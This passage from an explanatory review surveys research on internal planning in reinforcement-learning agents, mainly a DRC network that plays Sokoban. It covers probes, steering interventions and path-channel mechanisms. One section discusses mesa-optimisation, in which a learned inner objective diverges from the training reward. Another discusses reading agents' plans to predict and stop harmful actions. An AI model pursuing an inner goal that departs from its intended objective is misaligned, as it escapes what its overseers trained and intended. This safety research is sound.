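Later experiments have changed the worlds of newer agents, though usually without separating the discovery of a change from acting on it, as LoCA does. *Mars* (2024) took a DreamerV3 agent trained in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools, and put it into worlds that broke some of the game's rules. Its average reward fell from 11.5 in the familiar world to 5.3 when the terrain changed, and to 1.2 when the terrain, the rules of survival and the steps for making things all changed. Even an excellent planner would have done badly at first, because its model described the old game.

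*Adaptive World Models* (2024) tested a change in reward by altering the target speed that simulated walking bodies had to match. The standard Dreamer agent struggled, while versions whose models took the current task into account adapted. The standard agent's problem was again at least partly its model, which has to predict the new rewards before imagined practice can improve the policy.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports how much further training a small robotic car needed to adapt. It needed about 10,000 steps after a single change in how the real car handled, and about 40,000 after the move from simulation to the real car. The car could practise the whole task again after each change, so a model-free agent could in principle have adapted too, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the recovery came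 from the world model.

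## Tests that give the agent more time to think

A player who looks up every move in a table gains nothing from an extra minute, while a player who works moves out may find a better one. Guez and colleagues used this difference to test whether a network with no built-in model plans. They gave trained Sokoban agents thinking steps, which are extra rounds of computation before the agent must act, and measured how many more levels the agents solved. The argument behind the test is short:

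1. A search finds better moves when it has more computation.
2. A stored habit gives the same move however long the agent waits.
3. So an agent that improves with thinking steps is probably searching.

An agent can search and still fail the test, because more computation doesn't always improve a search. MuZero's results with 625 simulations per move are an example.

A positive result is evidence of search only if the claim about habits is true. It is true of a lookup table, and of any network that computes each move from scratch in one fixed pass. But a recurrent network's activations can change from step to step even when its input stays the same. Its choice of move can then change too, and search is only one possible reason.

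*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) extends the Markov decision process with a "thought state" and with thought actions, which change the thought state but bring no reward and don't affect the world. In the paper's example, an agent stands on a line of ten positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Its habit is to walk left in one thought state and right in the other. An agent that starts with the bad habit soon learns to take a thought action first and then walk to the goal. The thought action only switches the agent to a better habit that it already had, and the agent doesn't compare any routes.

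Hanna and Corrado also prove that the best policy in such a world never pauses, because a pause delays the reward. With more training, the agent in the example learns to walk right immediately. However, the proof assumes the policy can store a separate move for every combination of state and thought state. Sokoban has far too many positions for a network to do this, so the network could still benefit from pauses after long training.

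### A network that keeps the shape of the board

DRC combines two standard components, a convolutional layer and an LSTM. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to each board square and its neighbours. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory and what it overwrites. The combination, called a ConvLSTM, has a memory with the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

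For each move, the network does the following:

1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a set of numbers for each square.
2. The bottom memory layer updates every square, using the encoded picture, its own previous output and the latest output of the top layer.
3. Each higher layer does the same, but uses the output of the layer below it.
4. The network repeats the updates in steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
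5. A small final network reads all the squares and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the return.

DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs them three times per move, making nine layer updates. It carries its memory over to the next move. During a thinking step, it makes another nine updates on the same picture while the player stays still.

Each update uses only a three-by-three block of squares, so detailed information can travel at most one square per update. The network also has a shortcut that feeds the average and maximum of each number over the whole board back to every square. These values show that something is on the board but not where it is.

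### Scores on Sokoban

Guez and colleagues trained DRC and six other networks by model-free reinforcement learning on unfiltered Sokoban levels and tested them on levels they had not seen.

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
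| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| Plain LSTM, three layers run three times | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with planning steps built into their architecture (I2A, ATreeC and the value iteration network) all did worse than a plain convolutional network. I2A may have been at a disadvantage. Its designers, who had reported that it solved 90 per cent of levels, trained its world model in advance and generated new levels continually, whereas Guez and colleagues trained the world model together with the agent on a fixed set of levels.

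These scores should be interpreted cautiously, because the ResNet solved 96 per cent of the levels, only 3 percentage points fewer than DRC, without being able to use thinking steps. It has no memory, so it computes every move from scratch.

Recurrence alone was not enough. The plain LSTM is recurrent, but it compresses the board into a single list of numbers and loses the layout. The number of layers also mattered. A DRC with one layer run nine times did worse than DRC(3,3). One with nine layers run once learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended up about as good. When Guez and colleagues trained on medium levels instead, the nine-layer version solved 94 per cent of medium test levels and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5 per cent.

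The nine-layer network also solved 80 per cent of the hard levels, in under 48 minutes. An explicit tree search guided by a small DRC solved more of them, 94 per cent, but took ten hours.

### Fewer levels and more boxes

To test generalisation, Guez and colleagues trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points better on its training levels than on new ones. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. The larger network generalised better, even though it might be expected to memorise more. The networks played the same levels many times, so the experiment shows that DRC(3,3) can learn from few different levels but doesn't show that it can learn from little practice.

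They also tested networks trained with four boxes on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by only 3.5 per cent and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5 per cent. I2A's reported drop in the same test was 34 per cent, although it has an explicit world model.

These results make it very unlikely that DRC memorised solutions. But it could still be using rules of thumb, which could work as well with seven boxes as with four.

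### Up to ten idle steps

Guez and colleagues tested this on medium levels because networks trained on unfiltered levels already solved almost all of the unfiltered ones. They made the agent stay idle for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Five trained networks each played the same 5,000 levels. The extra steps raised the success of DRC networks by about 5 per cent but did not help a plain LSTM.

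The LSTM is also recurrent but did not improve with extra time, so running a recurrent network for longer is not enough to produce the gain. However, the LSTM was a much weaker player and had no board-shaped memory, so the comparison doesn't show which of DRC's abilities benefits from the extra time.

The choice of levels probably also made the gain larger. The medium set consists of levels that a DRC without memory between steps failed to solve, so a network that can carry a calculation from one step to the next is likely to have an advantage on them.

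*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) replicated the result. After two billion training steps, its DRC(3,3) network solved 99.3 per cent of unfiltered test levels and 76.6 per cent of medium ones. Six thinking steps raised its success on medium levels by 4.7 per cent, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. The effect varied much more on individual levels. In a public collection, the network solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, and it solved another only with 128.

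Most of the benefit appeared in the first 70 million steps of training, less than 4 per cent of the total. It grew a little until about 200 million steps, then remained steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels. Thinking also had fewer failures left to correct, because the network's success on medium levels without thinking steps rose from 48 per cent after 100 million training steps to 77 per cent at the end. The decline also resembles Hanna and Corrado's example, in which the agent gradually learns to do without its pauses.

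Thinking steps seem to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, the same kind of mistake as blocking the doorway in the two-room level. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions.

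### Walking in circles

In ordinary training the agent cannot stand still, but Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a loop, returning to where it started without touching a box. They call this pacing. In their version of the game, the agent loses 0.1 points per move. A loop also delays every later reward, and with their discount factor of 0.97, a four-move loop makes those rewards worth 11 per cent less. Since the whole board is visible, the agent learns nothing new by walking around it.

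Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that pacing gives the network more computation before it makes a move it can't undo. The timing fits, because most of the 13,702 loops they recorded on medium levels began within the first five moves. If they are right, the loops should become unnecessary when the network gets its computation in another way, and three experiments support this:

- Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75 per cent of the early loops.
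- When the agent was about to walk a loop, the researchers gave it the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after the loop.
- They retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, which cost between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The cheaper this action was, the more often the agent used it, but the total number of steps it spent in loops or standing still stayed roughly the same.

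Some loops are probably accidental, since thinking steps did not remove all of them. DRC(1,1) also paces, and thinking steps removed about 60 per cent of its early loops. A probe trained to detect from the activations whether the agent was in a loop did poorly, so the network may not represent that it is pacing.

Pacing makes the thinking-time result more convincing because it occurs in normal play and persisted through two billion steps of training, even though every loop lowered the agent's score. Forced idle steps never occurred in training, so a gain from them alone might have little to do with how the agent normally plays.

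### A network that chooses when to imagine

In DRC, researchers have to work out what the extra computation does. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a network built so that the researchers already knew what its extra computation does. The agent navigates a four-by-four maze with a hidden reward. Once it finds the reward, it jumps to a random square and has to return to the reward, as many times as it can in 20 seconds.

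At each point, the agent can move, which takes 400 milliseconds of its time, or imagine a route, which takes 120. To imagine a route, it draws up to eight actions from its own policy and uses a learned world model to predict where they lead. It then receives the imagined actions and a prediction of whether they reached the goal as input. Jensen and colleagues built in the ability to imagine routes, so the agent is model-based and can plan at decision time by design, but it had to learn from rewards when to use this ability.

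After training, the agent imagined a route at about 30 per cent of its decision points. It did so more often when it was far from the goal and at the start of a new attempt. The 94 people who played the same game also paused longest in these situations. The researchers estimated each person's thinking time by allowing for the time needed to see the maze and press a key, which they measured in separate rounds with the best route marked.

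People's thinking time correlated modestly, at 0.19, with the agent's probability of imagining a route in the same situation. Distance to the goal alone was a better predictor of thinking time, with a correlation of 0.27. Once Jensen and colleagues accounted for distance, the agent's correlation fell to 0.07, which was still above chance.

Their experiments on the agent itself are more informative. When they made it imagine more routes before returning to the goal, it needed fewer moves, and this improvement continued up to at least 15 routes. They then repeated the test but kept the results of the imagined routes from reaching the network. The network had as many rounds of computation as before, but the benefit was much smaller, so most of the improvement came from the content of the routes, not from extra time. Imagining a route that reached the goal also made the agent more likely to take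 that route's first step, while imagining one that missed the goal made it less likely to do so.

Jensen and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from rats. After a rat's hippocampus represented a route, the rat was more likely to take the first step of that route if it led to the goal than if it didn't. The recordings can't show whether the brain activity caused the choice.

### Why time might help

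Jensen and colleagues built the channel that carried their agent's imagined routes, so they could block those routes. DRC has no such channel to block, so its gain from thinking steps has several possible explanations.

| What the extra steps might do | A test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Let the activations settle into their normal range | Show a different level during the thinking steps, then switch | The gain survives |
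| Carry information across the board | Add dead ends without making the solution longer | The network needs no more steps than before |
| Select a better habit that the network has stored | Use levels that need solutions unlike any in training | The gain disappears |
| Improve a single rough solution by rules of thumb | Look for competing plans in the activations | There are none |
| Search among possible futures | Add dead ends, and look for competing plans | The network needs more steps, and its activations contain several plans and some measure of how good each is |

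The network's need for time to settle is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Settling should take about as long on every level, but levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. Bush and colleagues also found a gain from five thinking steps, and they report that it became reliable during training only once probes could read the agent's plans well. Settling alone would not explain that timing.

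The time information takes to cross the board probably matters. In principle, it can cross an eight-by-eight playing area in the nine updates the network makes per move, but routes bend and the network is slower than its theoretical limit. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that on a 20-by-20 level, the activations marking a box's route extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps. At about two squares per step from each end, a long route on an ordinary board could easily take several steps to complete.

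More thinking time does not always let an agent plan longer routes, though. Taufeeque and colleagues tested DRC on zigzag levels, where the agent has to push boxes through a series of long lanes. To use larger boards, they replaced the network's final stage with a simple probe that works at any board size. The network solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on all larger ones, no matter how many thinking steps it had. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces such failures to a signal that fades as the route gets longer. The paper reports that making the weights that update the network's memory 20 per cent stronger let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

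Spreading information can be part of searching. A value iteration network plans by passing values from square to square, and a network that marks where a box could go next is already computing what pushes would do. The key question is whether the network also detects that a route fails and replaces it with a better one.

The behavioural evidence on this is limited. Taufeeque and colleagues compared DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the most promising partial solution. The number of positions A* examined was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps DRC needed. This counts against a search that works like A*, but different levels could be difficult for another kind of search. They also failed to find activations that represent a separate value for each competing plan. They conclude, with low confidence, that DRC doesn't generate several plans and choose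 the one with the highest predicted value, and that it may instead refine its plan with heuristics.

Gradual refinement and search are the hardest explanations to tell apart from behavior alone, because both produce better results with more time, take longer on harder levels, and can replace a hasty push with a better one. The thinking-time results are good evidence that DRC works on the current level for several steps before committing to a move. Researchers have to examine what its activations represent during those steps to find out whether it is comparing possible futures.

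## Reading and changing the plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues found that DRC's memory, which is laid out like the board, represents the moves the agent is going to make. This representation becomes more accurate while the player stands still, and researchers can alter it to send the agent another way. A later study traced how the network's weights produce it.

### Two questions about every square

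Bush and colleagues expected an agent that planned in Sokoban to keep track of two things for each square:

- whether the player will step onto the square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction
- whether the player will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it play 3,000 levels and then labelled every square at every step. They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the agent's activations and tested the probes on 1,000 other levels.

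The smallest probe takes as input only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square in question. With five possible outputs, it has 160 weights. That is far too few to solve a Sokoban level, so if the probe correctly predicts which way a box will leave a square, the network has already done most of the computation needed for that prediction.

Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore used a score called F1. For each answer, it combines precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how many of the squares with that answer it finds):

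F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers, so each rare direction counts as much as "never". A perfect probe scores 1. The table gives the macro F1 scores, with the range across the network's three layers.

| What the probe sees | Player's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the activations | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
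| Three-by-three squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Three-by-three squares of the activations | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

Including the neighbouring squares in the input doubles the score of the probes that read the raw board but adds little for those that read the activations. The network therefore seems to store information about each square at that square. Bush and colleagues also tested a variant of the first question, asking in which direction the player will leave a square, and the one-square probes did moderately worse. This fits the rules of the game, since the player pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

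The raw board is a fairly easy baseline to beat. After nine updates per move, the activations might describe the layout so well that a probe could predict the likely routes even if the network hadn't chosen any, and only interventions can rule this out.

### Plans that change while the player stands still

When the probes' outputs are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected lines from boxes to targets. The lines often contain mistakes, with more in the player's path than in the box routes. Most of these mistakes disappear a few moves later.

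Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five thinking steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, during which the probes' scores rose in all three layers. The scores measure how well the probes' arrows match what the agent later did, so the rise shows that the arrows got closer to the agent's eventual actions, but not that those actions were better than the ones the arrows showed earlier.

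A second experiment shows improvement more directly. The researchers built levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but shuts the player out of the corridor. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
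|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

In the longest corridors, the arrows show how the plan changed during the extra steps. At first, the agent planned to push the box into the entrance. The player's planned path then grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and when it reached the entrance, the agent's plan changed to pushing the box out of the way.

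Each extra step corresponded to about four squares of corridor, so these results may reflect only the time information takes to cross the board.

Other hand-built levels tested whether the network revises its planned routes. In some, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then changed to lead one of them to a different target. In all five published examples where the researchers put a wall across a planned route, the network found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shortcut in three of five examples. It also drew routes from boxes to targets on boards with no player, though it sometimes erased them later. The researchers designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

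### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues altered the agent's internal plan to test whether it guides the agent's behavior. They designed 25 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which one box could reach its target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to produce 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter route.

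The researchers added a probe's 32 weights for the desired answer to the 32 numbers at a square. They did this in two places:

1. At every square of the short route, they added the weights for "never", and repeated this at every step.
2. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it, until the player or the box had made that move.

An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the intervention with weights from untrained, random probes, scaled to about the same size.

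| Layer changed | Player's path, trained probe | Player's path, random probe | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, but their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across probes. Some disturbances along the short route are probably enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever they represent. The trained probes did much better in most cases, but the evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer.

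Making an agent succeed where it normally fails is harder, because random disturbance is unlikely to help. The researchers tried this on 200 more levels with a box at the entrance to a corridor. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of them on its own, but it could solve them if the researchers added an arrow that led the player into the corridor or one that pushed the box aside.

In the second layer, the player's arrow was highly successful and the box's arrow did no better than a random one. In the third layer, the box's arrow was the more successful of the two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its plans in the second layer or just after it. The result with the player's arrow is more informative than the detours, because the researchers changed only the player's planned path, and the agent changed what it did with the box.

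### Channels that store moves

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports a simpler way to read the plan. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a map called a channel, so a network with three layers has 96 channels. The researchers inspected all 96 in a DRC(3,3) network trained on two billion steps of Sokoban, and they could read many of them without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

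| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Player moves in one direction | 10 |
| Moves in several directions | 29 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. Some are short-term and hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others are long-term and hold moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first, and then the short-term channel takes it over, so the drawing contains some information about order.

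To test how much the agent depends on these channels, the researchers erased what they carried over from one step to the next. The network could still recompute the channels from the current board, so it lost only its memory of earlier planning. Erasing the 59 path channels this way lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this gap, because erasing a random 37 path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

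The team also edited channels to change the agent's next move. The table shows how often this worked in 10,000 moves.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Player path channels only | 53.2% |
| Box moves, using a probe | 82.5% |
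| Player moves, using a probe | 20.7% |

The highest scores, which came from editing the next-move channels, are the weakest evidence of planning. These channels pass the chosen move to the network's output, so editing them is almost the same as editing the output itself. The score for player paths is low partly because the player-path channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included all kinds of moves.

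Probes do worse here because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that probes find a predictive representation, not a causal one. This conclusion is convincing for the player's moves but less so for box moves, where the difference between 86.3 and 82.5 per cent is small and each figure has an uncertainty of more than two points. Bush and colleagues also used their probes to steer an agent through whole levels, so those probes must have captured at least part of what drives the agent's behaviour.

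### How the network draws a route

Since single channels represent single directions, the researchers could read the planning procedure from the kernels, the small sets of weights that link each square to its neighbours. The procedure is easiest to follow on a small board, somewhat simplified:

```
#######
#@    #
# $   #
#     #
#   . #
#     #
#######
```

The box has to go two squares down and two to the right. The player can push it down first or right first, and the two routes are equally long.

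One set of kernels responds to the picture of the board and starts the routes. It puts "down" and "right" marks on the box's square. It also works backwards from the target, putting a "right" mark on the square to the target's left and a "down" mark on the square above it, because a box pushed in the marked direction from either square would land on the target.

A second set, the plan extension kernels, lengthens the routes. A "down" mark at the box produces another one square below, where the box would be after the push. At the target end, the same thing happens in reverse. Separate kernels handle turns by connecting a "down" mark to a "right" mark. They are weaker than the kernels that carry straight on, so routes tend to turn only when they have to. After a few updates, the marks from both ends have met:

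```
#######
#@    #
# +>v #
# v v #
# >>. #
#     #
#######
```

A "v" means down, ">" means right, and the plus sign on the box's square means both. The agent can push the box only one way, so only one of the two marks can remain. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other wherever they are active on the same square, and the stronger mark remains. Nothing on this board favours either route, but the network's weights happen to be slightly biased towards "down", so the "right" mark fades, along with the route that goes right first.

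The network then copies the winning route to the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player has to push the box down from the square above it. Other kernels find the player's path to that square, and the next-move channels pick out the first step of that path, here a step to the right.

Now suppose there is a wall directly above the target. The kernels put a negative value on that square in the path channels. The plan extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value travels back along the route that goes right first and erases that route from the blocked end. If the route had a fork, an alternative branch could then grow from the fork. The researchers call this a form of backtracking.

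On a similar board with two equally good routes, both appeared during the network's first step, but only one remained active at the box's square by the end of the second. When the researchers removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

### Testing the account on harder boards

The researchers ran a harder test of pruning on a 20-by-20 level. The route that grew backwards from the target first continued straight, then turned at one wall and ran into another. A negative value spread back from the second wall, the route weakened back to an earlier fork, and the correct branch replaced it. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network's route went straight through it.

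They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels in which a mark suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive preserved the mark 85.1 per cent of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the difference to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions. Pruning from obstacles therefore explains most of these sudden losses in long-term plans, but perhaps only half of those in plans for the next few moves.

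The network fails on a 40-by-40 version of the same level because its marks fade after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2, the change that also helped on zigzag levels, kept the marks strong enough for the network to solve the level. With a factor of 1.4, the route got stuck in a loop and the activations became chaotic. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, but its detailed results point to 1.2. The researchers knew where to look because they understood the mechanism, although they also tried strengthening other groups of weights, with less success.

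The researchers also tested how the network chooses between routes of different lengths by putting two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network normally finds short routes because they take fewer updates to complete, and it doesn't seem to measure their length.

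Four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, had largely the same parts. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 path channels in each, compared with 38 in the original, along with similar plan extension kernels. Most also had the suppression between directions. The comparison covers only the structures, not the ablations or the larger boards, but it suggests that the first network's structure was unlikely to be due to chance.

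### Does the network evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The evidence that the Sokoban agent forms plans and acts on them is strong. Two teams found its planned routes by different methods, changing a route changes the agent's moves, and erasing the routes between steps removes more than half of its ability on medium levels.

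The case is weakest on evaluation, although the network does make predictions. The kernel for "right" moves a mark to the square where a push to the right would put the box. This is a small piece of a transition model, which the network learned without being trained to predict the next state. The network also rejects routes in a basic way, by discarding one that would run into a wall.

The negative numbers that spread from square to square count as predictions if they stand for possible events and the network treats the routes accordingly. Both seem to be true here, because changing the value at the wall made the network plan as if the wall weren't there. The spread of a negative number doesn't look like a prediction on its own, but the same is true of any single operation in a search.

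The network chooses between routes by taking the first to connect, without working out what either is worth. This needn't disqualify it as a planner. Breadth-first search, a standard planning algorithm, examines all routes of one step, then all routes of two steps, and so on, and stops at the first that reaches the goal. It doesn't compare lengths either, and finds the shortest route only because of the order in which it searches. If it started with two half-finished routes, it could make the same mistake as the network and pick the longer one. This way of choosing suits an agent that only has to reach a goal, but would work badly if the routes led to different rewards.

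A bigger gap concerns how moves affect one another. In the level with the doorway, the fatal push doesn't run into a wall, but the box will later block the player from the other room. Predicting this seems to require some representation of the board after the push. In the corridor experiments, the network could avoid such mistakes when its map of future moves showed the player walking through the entrance, which conflicted with leaving a box there. Checking a single map for conflicts is simpler than simulating one board after another. Bush and colleagues looked for information about single squares, so they could have missed representations of whole future boards.

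*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how the agent plans a route for a box, but not how it decides when to leave one box and work on another. The paper also reports that moving the player by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

On this evidence, the network meets the condition in a limited way. It predicts where pushes would take a box, drops routes that can't be completed, and changes some plans that conflict. Nobody has shown that it predicts how good a completed plan would be.

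### An optimiser inside the network?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* makes the bolder claim that this network is a mesa-optimiser. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Training optimises a network's weights to increase reward, and if the resulting network is itself an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser.

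The idea matters in AI safety because the inner objective may differ from the reward used in training. A network could learn to pursue something that correlated with reward during training, and keep pursuing it capably in situations where the correlation no longer holds.

The Sokoban network has an internal planning process, and the researchers argue that its path channels also work as a value function, because targets produce positive values, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network chooses the stronger route. They add that this internal value differs from the training reward. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1 points, but a route's strength doesn't fall as the route gets longer, which is why the network could choose a 13-square route over a 7-square one.

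The first part is fairly persuasive, because the network builds several candidate routes and eliminates some of them. The second depends on what counts as an explicit objective. The network has no number that scores a complete plan. Its tendency to connect boxes to targets comes from the kernels that start routes at both and from the rules for extending those routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the preference for short routes as implicit in the procedure. A critic could say that the whole objective is implicit in the same way, and that the network searches for routes to targets but has no representation of a goal that could be swapped for another.

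It is also a weak example of a goal that departs from the training reward. The network chose the longer route only after researchers placed two unfinished routes in its memory. In ordinary play, the first route to connect is usually the shortest, so the missing step penalty makes little difference. The researchers call the discrepancy benign, and it might be better described as a shortcut in the search than as a different aim. The network is still useful for studying mesa-optimisation because it shows in detail how model-free training can produce a search, but it provides little evidence about whether learned searches tend to develop goals that differ from the training reward.

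### Other networks and other games

DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban because its memory is shaped like the board and its kernels are local, like the game's moves, which affect only neighbouring squares. This raises the question of whether a network without these advantages would learn to plan.

Bush and colleagues tested several variants of the design, including a DRC with one layer that runs nine times per move and one with nine layers that each run once. Both networks represented the player's steps and the box pushes, and interventions could steer both. The nine-layer network represented the steps and pushes robustly only from the sixth layer up. It does a single round of computation per move, like an ordinary recurrent network, so the repeated rounds that give DRC its name aren't essential.

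The ResNet is a more surprising case because it has no memory between moves. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. The accuracy of one-square probes peaked at about the tenth block for box pushes and at about the sixteenth for the player's steps. The network may therefore work out the box routes first and then how the player should move. In two of the four published examples, it had a complete plan for the boxes by the tenth layer.

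Interventions on the ResNet were very successful in the first layer, although probes decoded the plan better from later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan in the first layer and then refines it. If they are right, an agent can plan within a single fixed pass, and a test of thinking time would not detect this planning.

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where the player eats food in a randomly generated maze while ghosts give chase. Probes gave preliminary evidence that this agent plans too. Unlike Sokoban, Mini PacMan has moving opponents, but it is also played on a small grid. The researchers say it is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their method also depends on making good guesses about what to look for, which would be much harder when studying a robot whose environment isn't divided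 into squares.

### Predicting what an agent will do

If researchers can read an agent's plans, they may be able to predict its actions and perhaps stop it before it does something harmful. Stephen Chung, Scott Niekum and David Krueger tested how well actions can be predicted in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They compared agents that have a built-in planning procedure with DRC, which they class as planning implicitly, and with an agent they class as not planning. They predicted the agents' actions in two ways, from the agent's internal computations and by simulating the agent in a learned world model.

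The plans of agents with a built-in planning procedure were much more useful for prediction than the activations of the other agents. Predictions of actions based on those plans were also less affected by errors in the world model than predictions based on simulation. The results were mixed for predicting whether certain events would happen.

A DRC can thus be a strong player and still be hard to predict. Bush and colleagues report that DRC outperformed MuZero at Sokoban in the same work. They also give a likely reason why its activations are less useful for predicting actions. The drawing may show several paths that the player will take at different times, and it is often unclear which comes first. An observer can probably find out whether the agent will push a certain box into a certain corner, but will have more trouble predicting its exact move eight steps ahead.

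### AI agents study the same question

AI research agents have since investigated Bush and colleagues' question. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used Station, an environment in which several language-model agents choose research projects, run experiments and read one another's papers. They gave six agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them to investigate whether model-free agents form internal plans and how such plans guide behaviour. The six agents worked without internet access or human help.

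Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 items and counted how many the research agents' final reports stated and supported with evidence. The agents averaged 8.3 items over three runs, or 75.8 per cent. They recovered almost all the findings about probes, but only 64 per cent of those about how plans form and 61 per cent of those about interventions. They missed the finding that the network plans forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6 and 19 per cent of the items.

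This result is a limited check on the original study. The scores measure agreement with Bush and colleagues, so an agent would get no credit for finding a mistake in that work. The models may also have seen the paper in training, since it appeared in April 2025 and some of them have knowledge cutoffs as late as January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the models did not produce most of the findings when asked directly, and that the agents had to support each finding with experiments. Stephen Chung co-wrote both studies. A language model did the scoring, and its judgments matched those of an original author in 64 of 66 cases.

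The agents could find activations that predicted future moves but had more difficulty showing what those activations did. One of the original authors also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the published findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details.

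## Look-ahead inside chess networks and language models

Researchers have found signs of look-ahead in both chess networks and language models. Moves in chess are less local than in Sokoban, since a rook can cross the whole board at once, and an opponent replies to every move. Language models have no board. In some chess positions, researchers have also found that a network represents the winning line but plays a different move.

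### A chess program without its search

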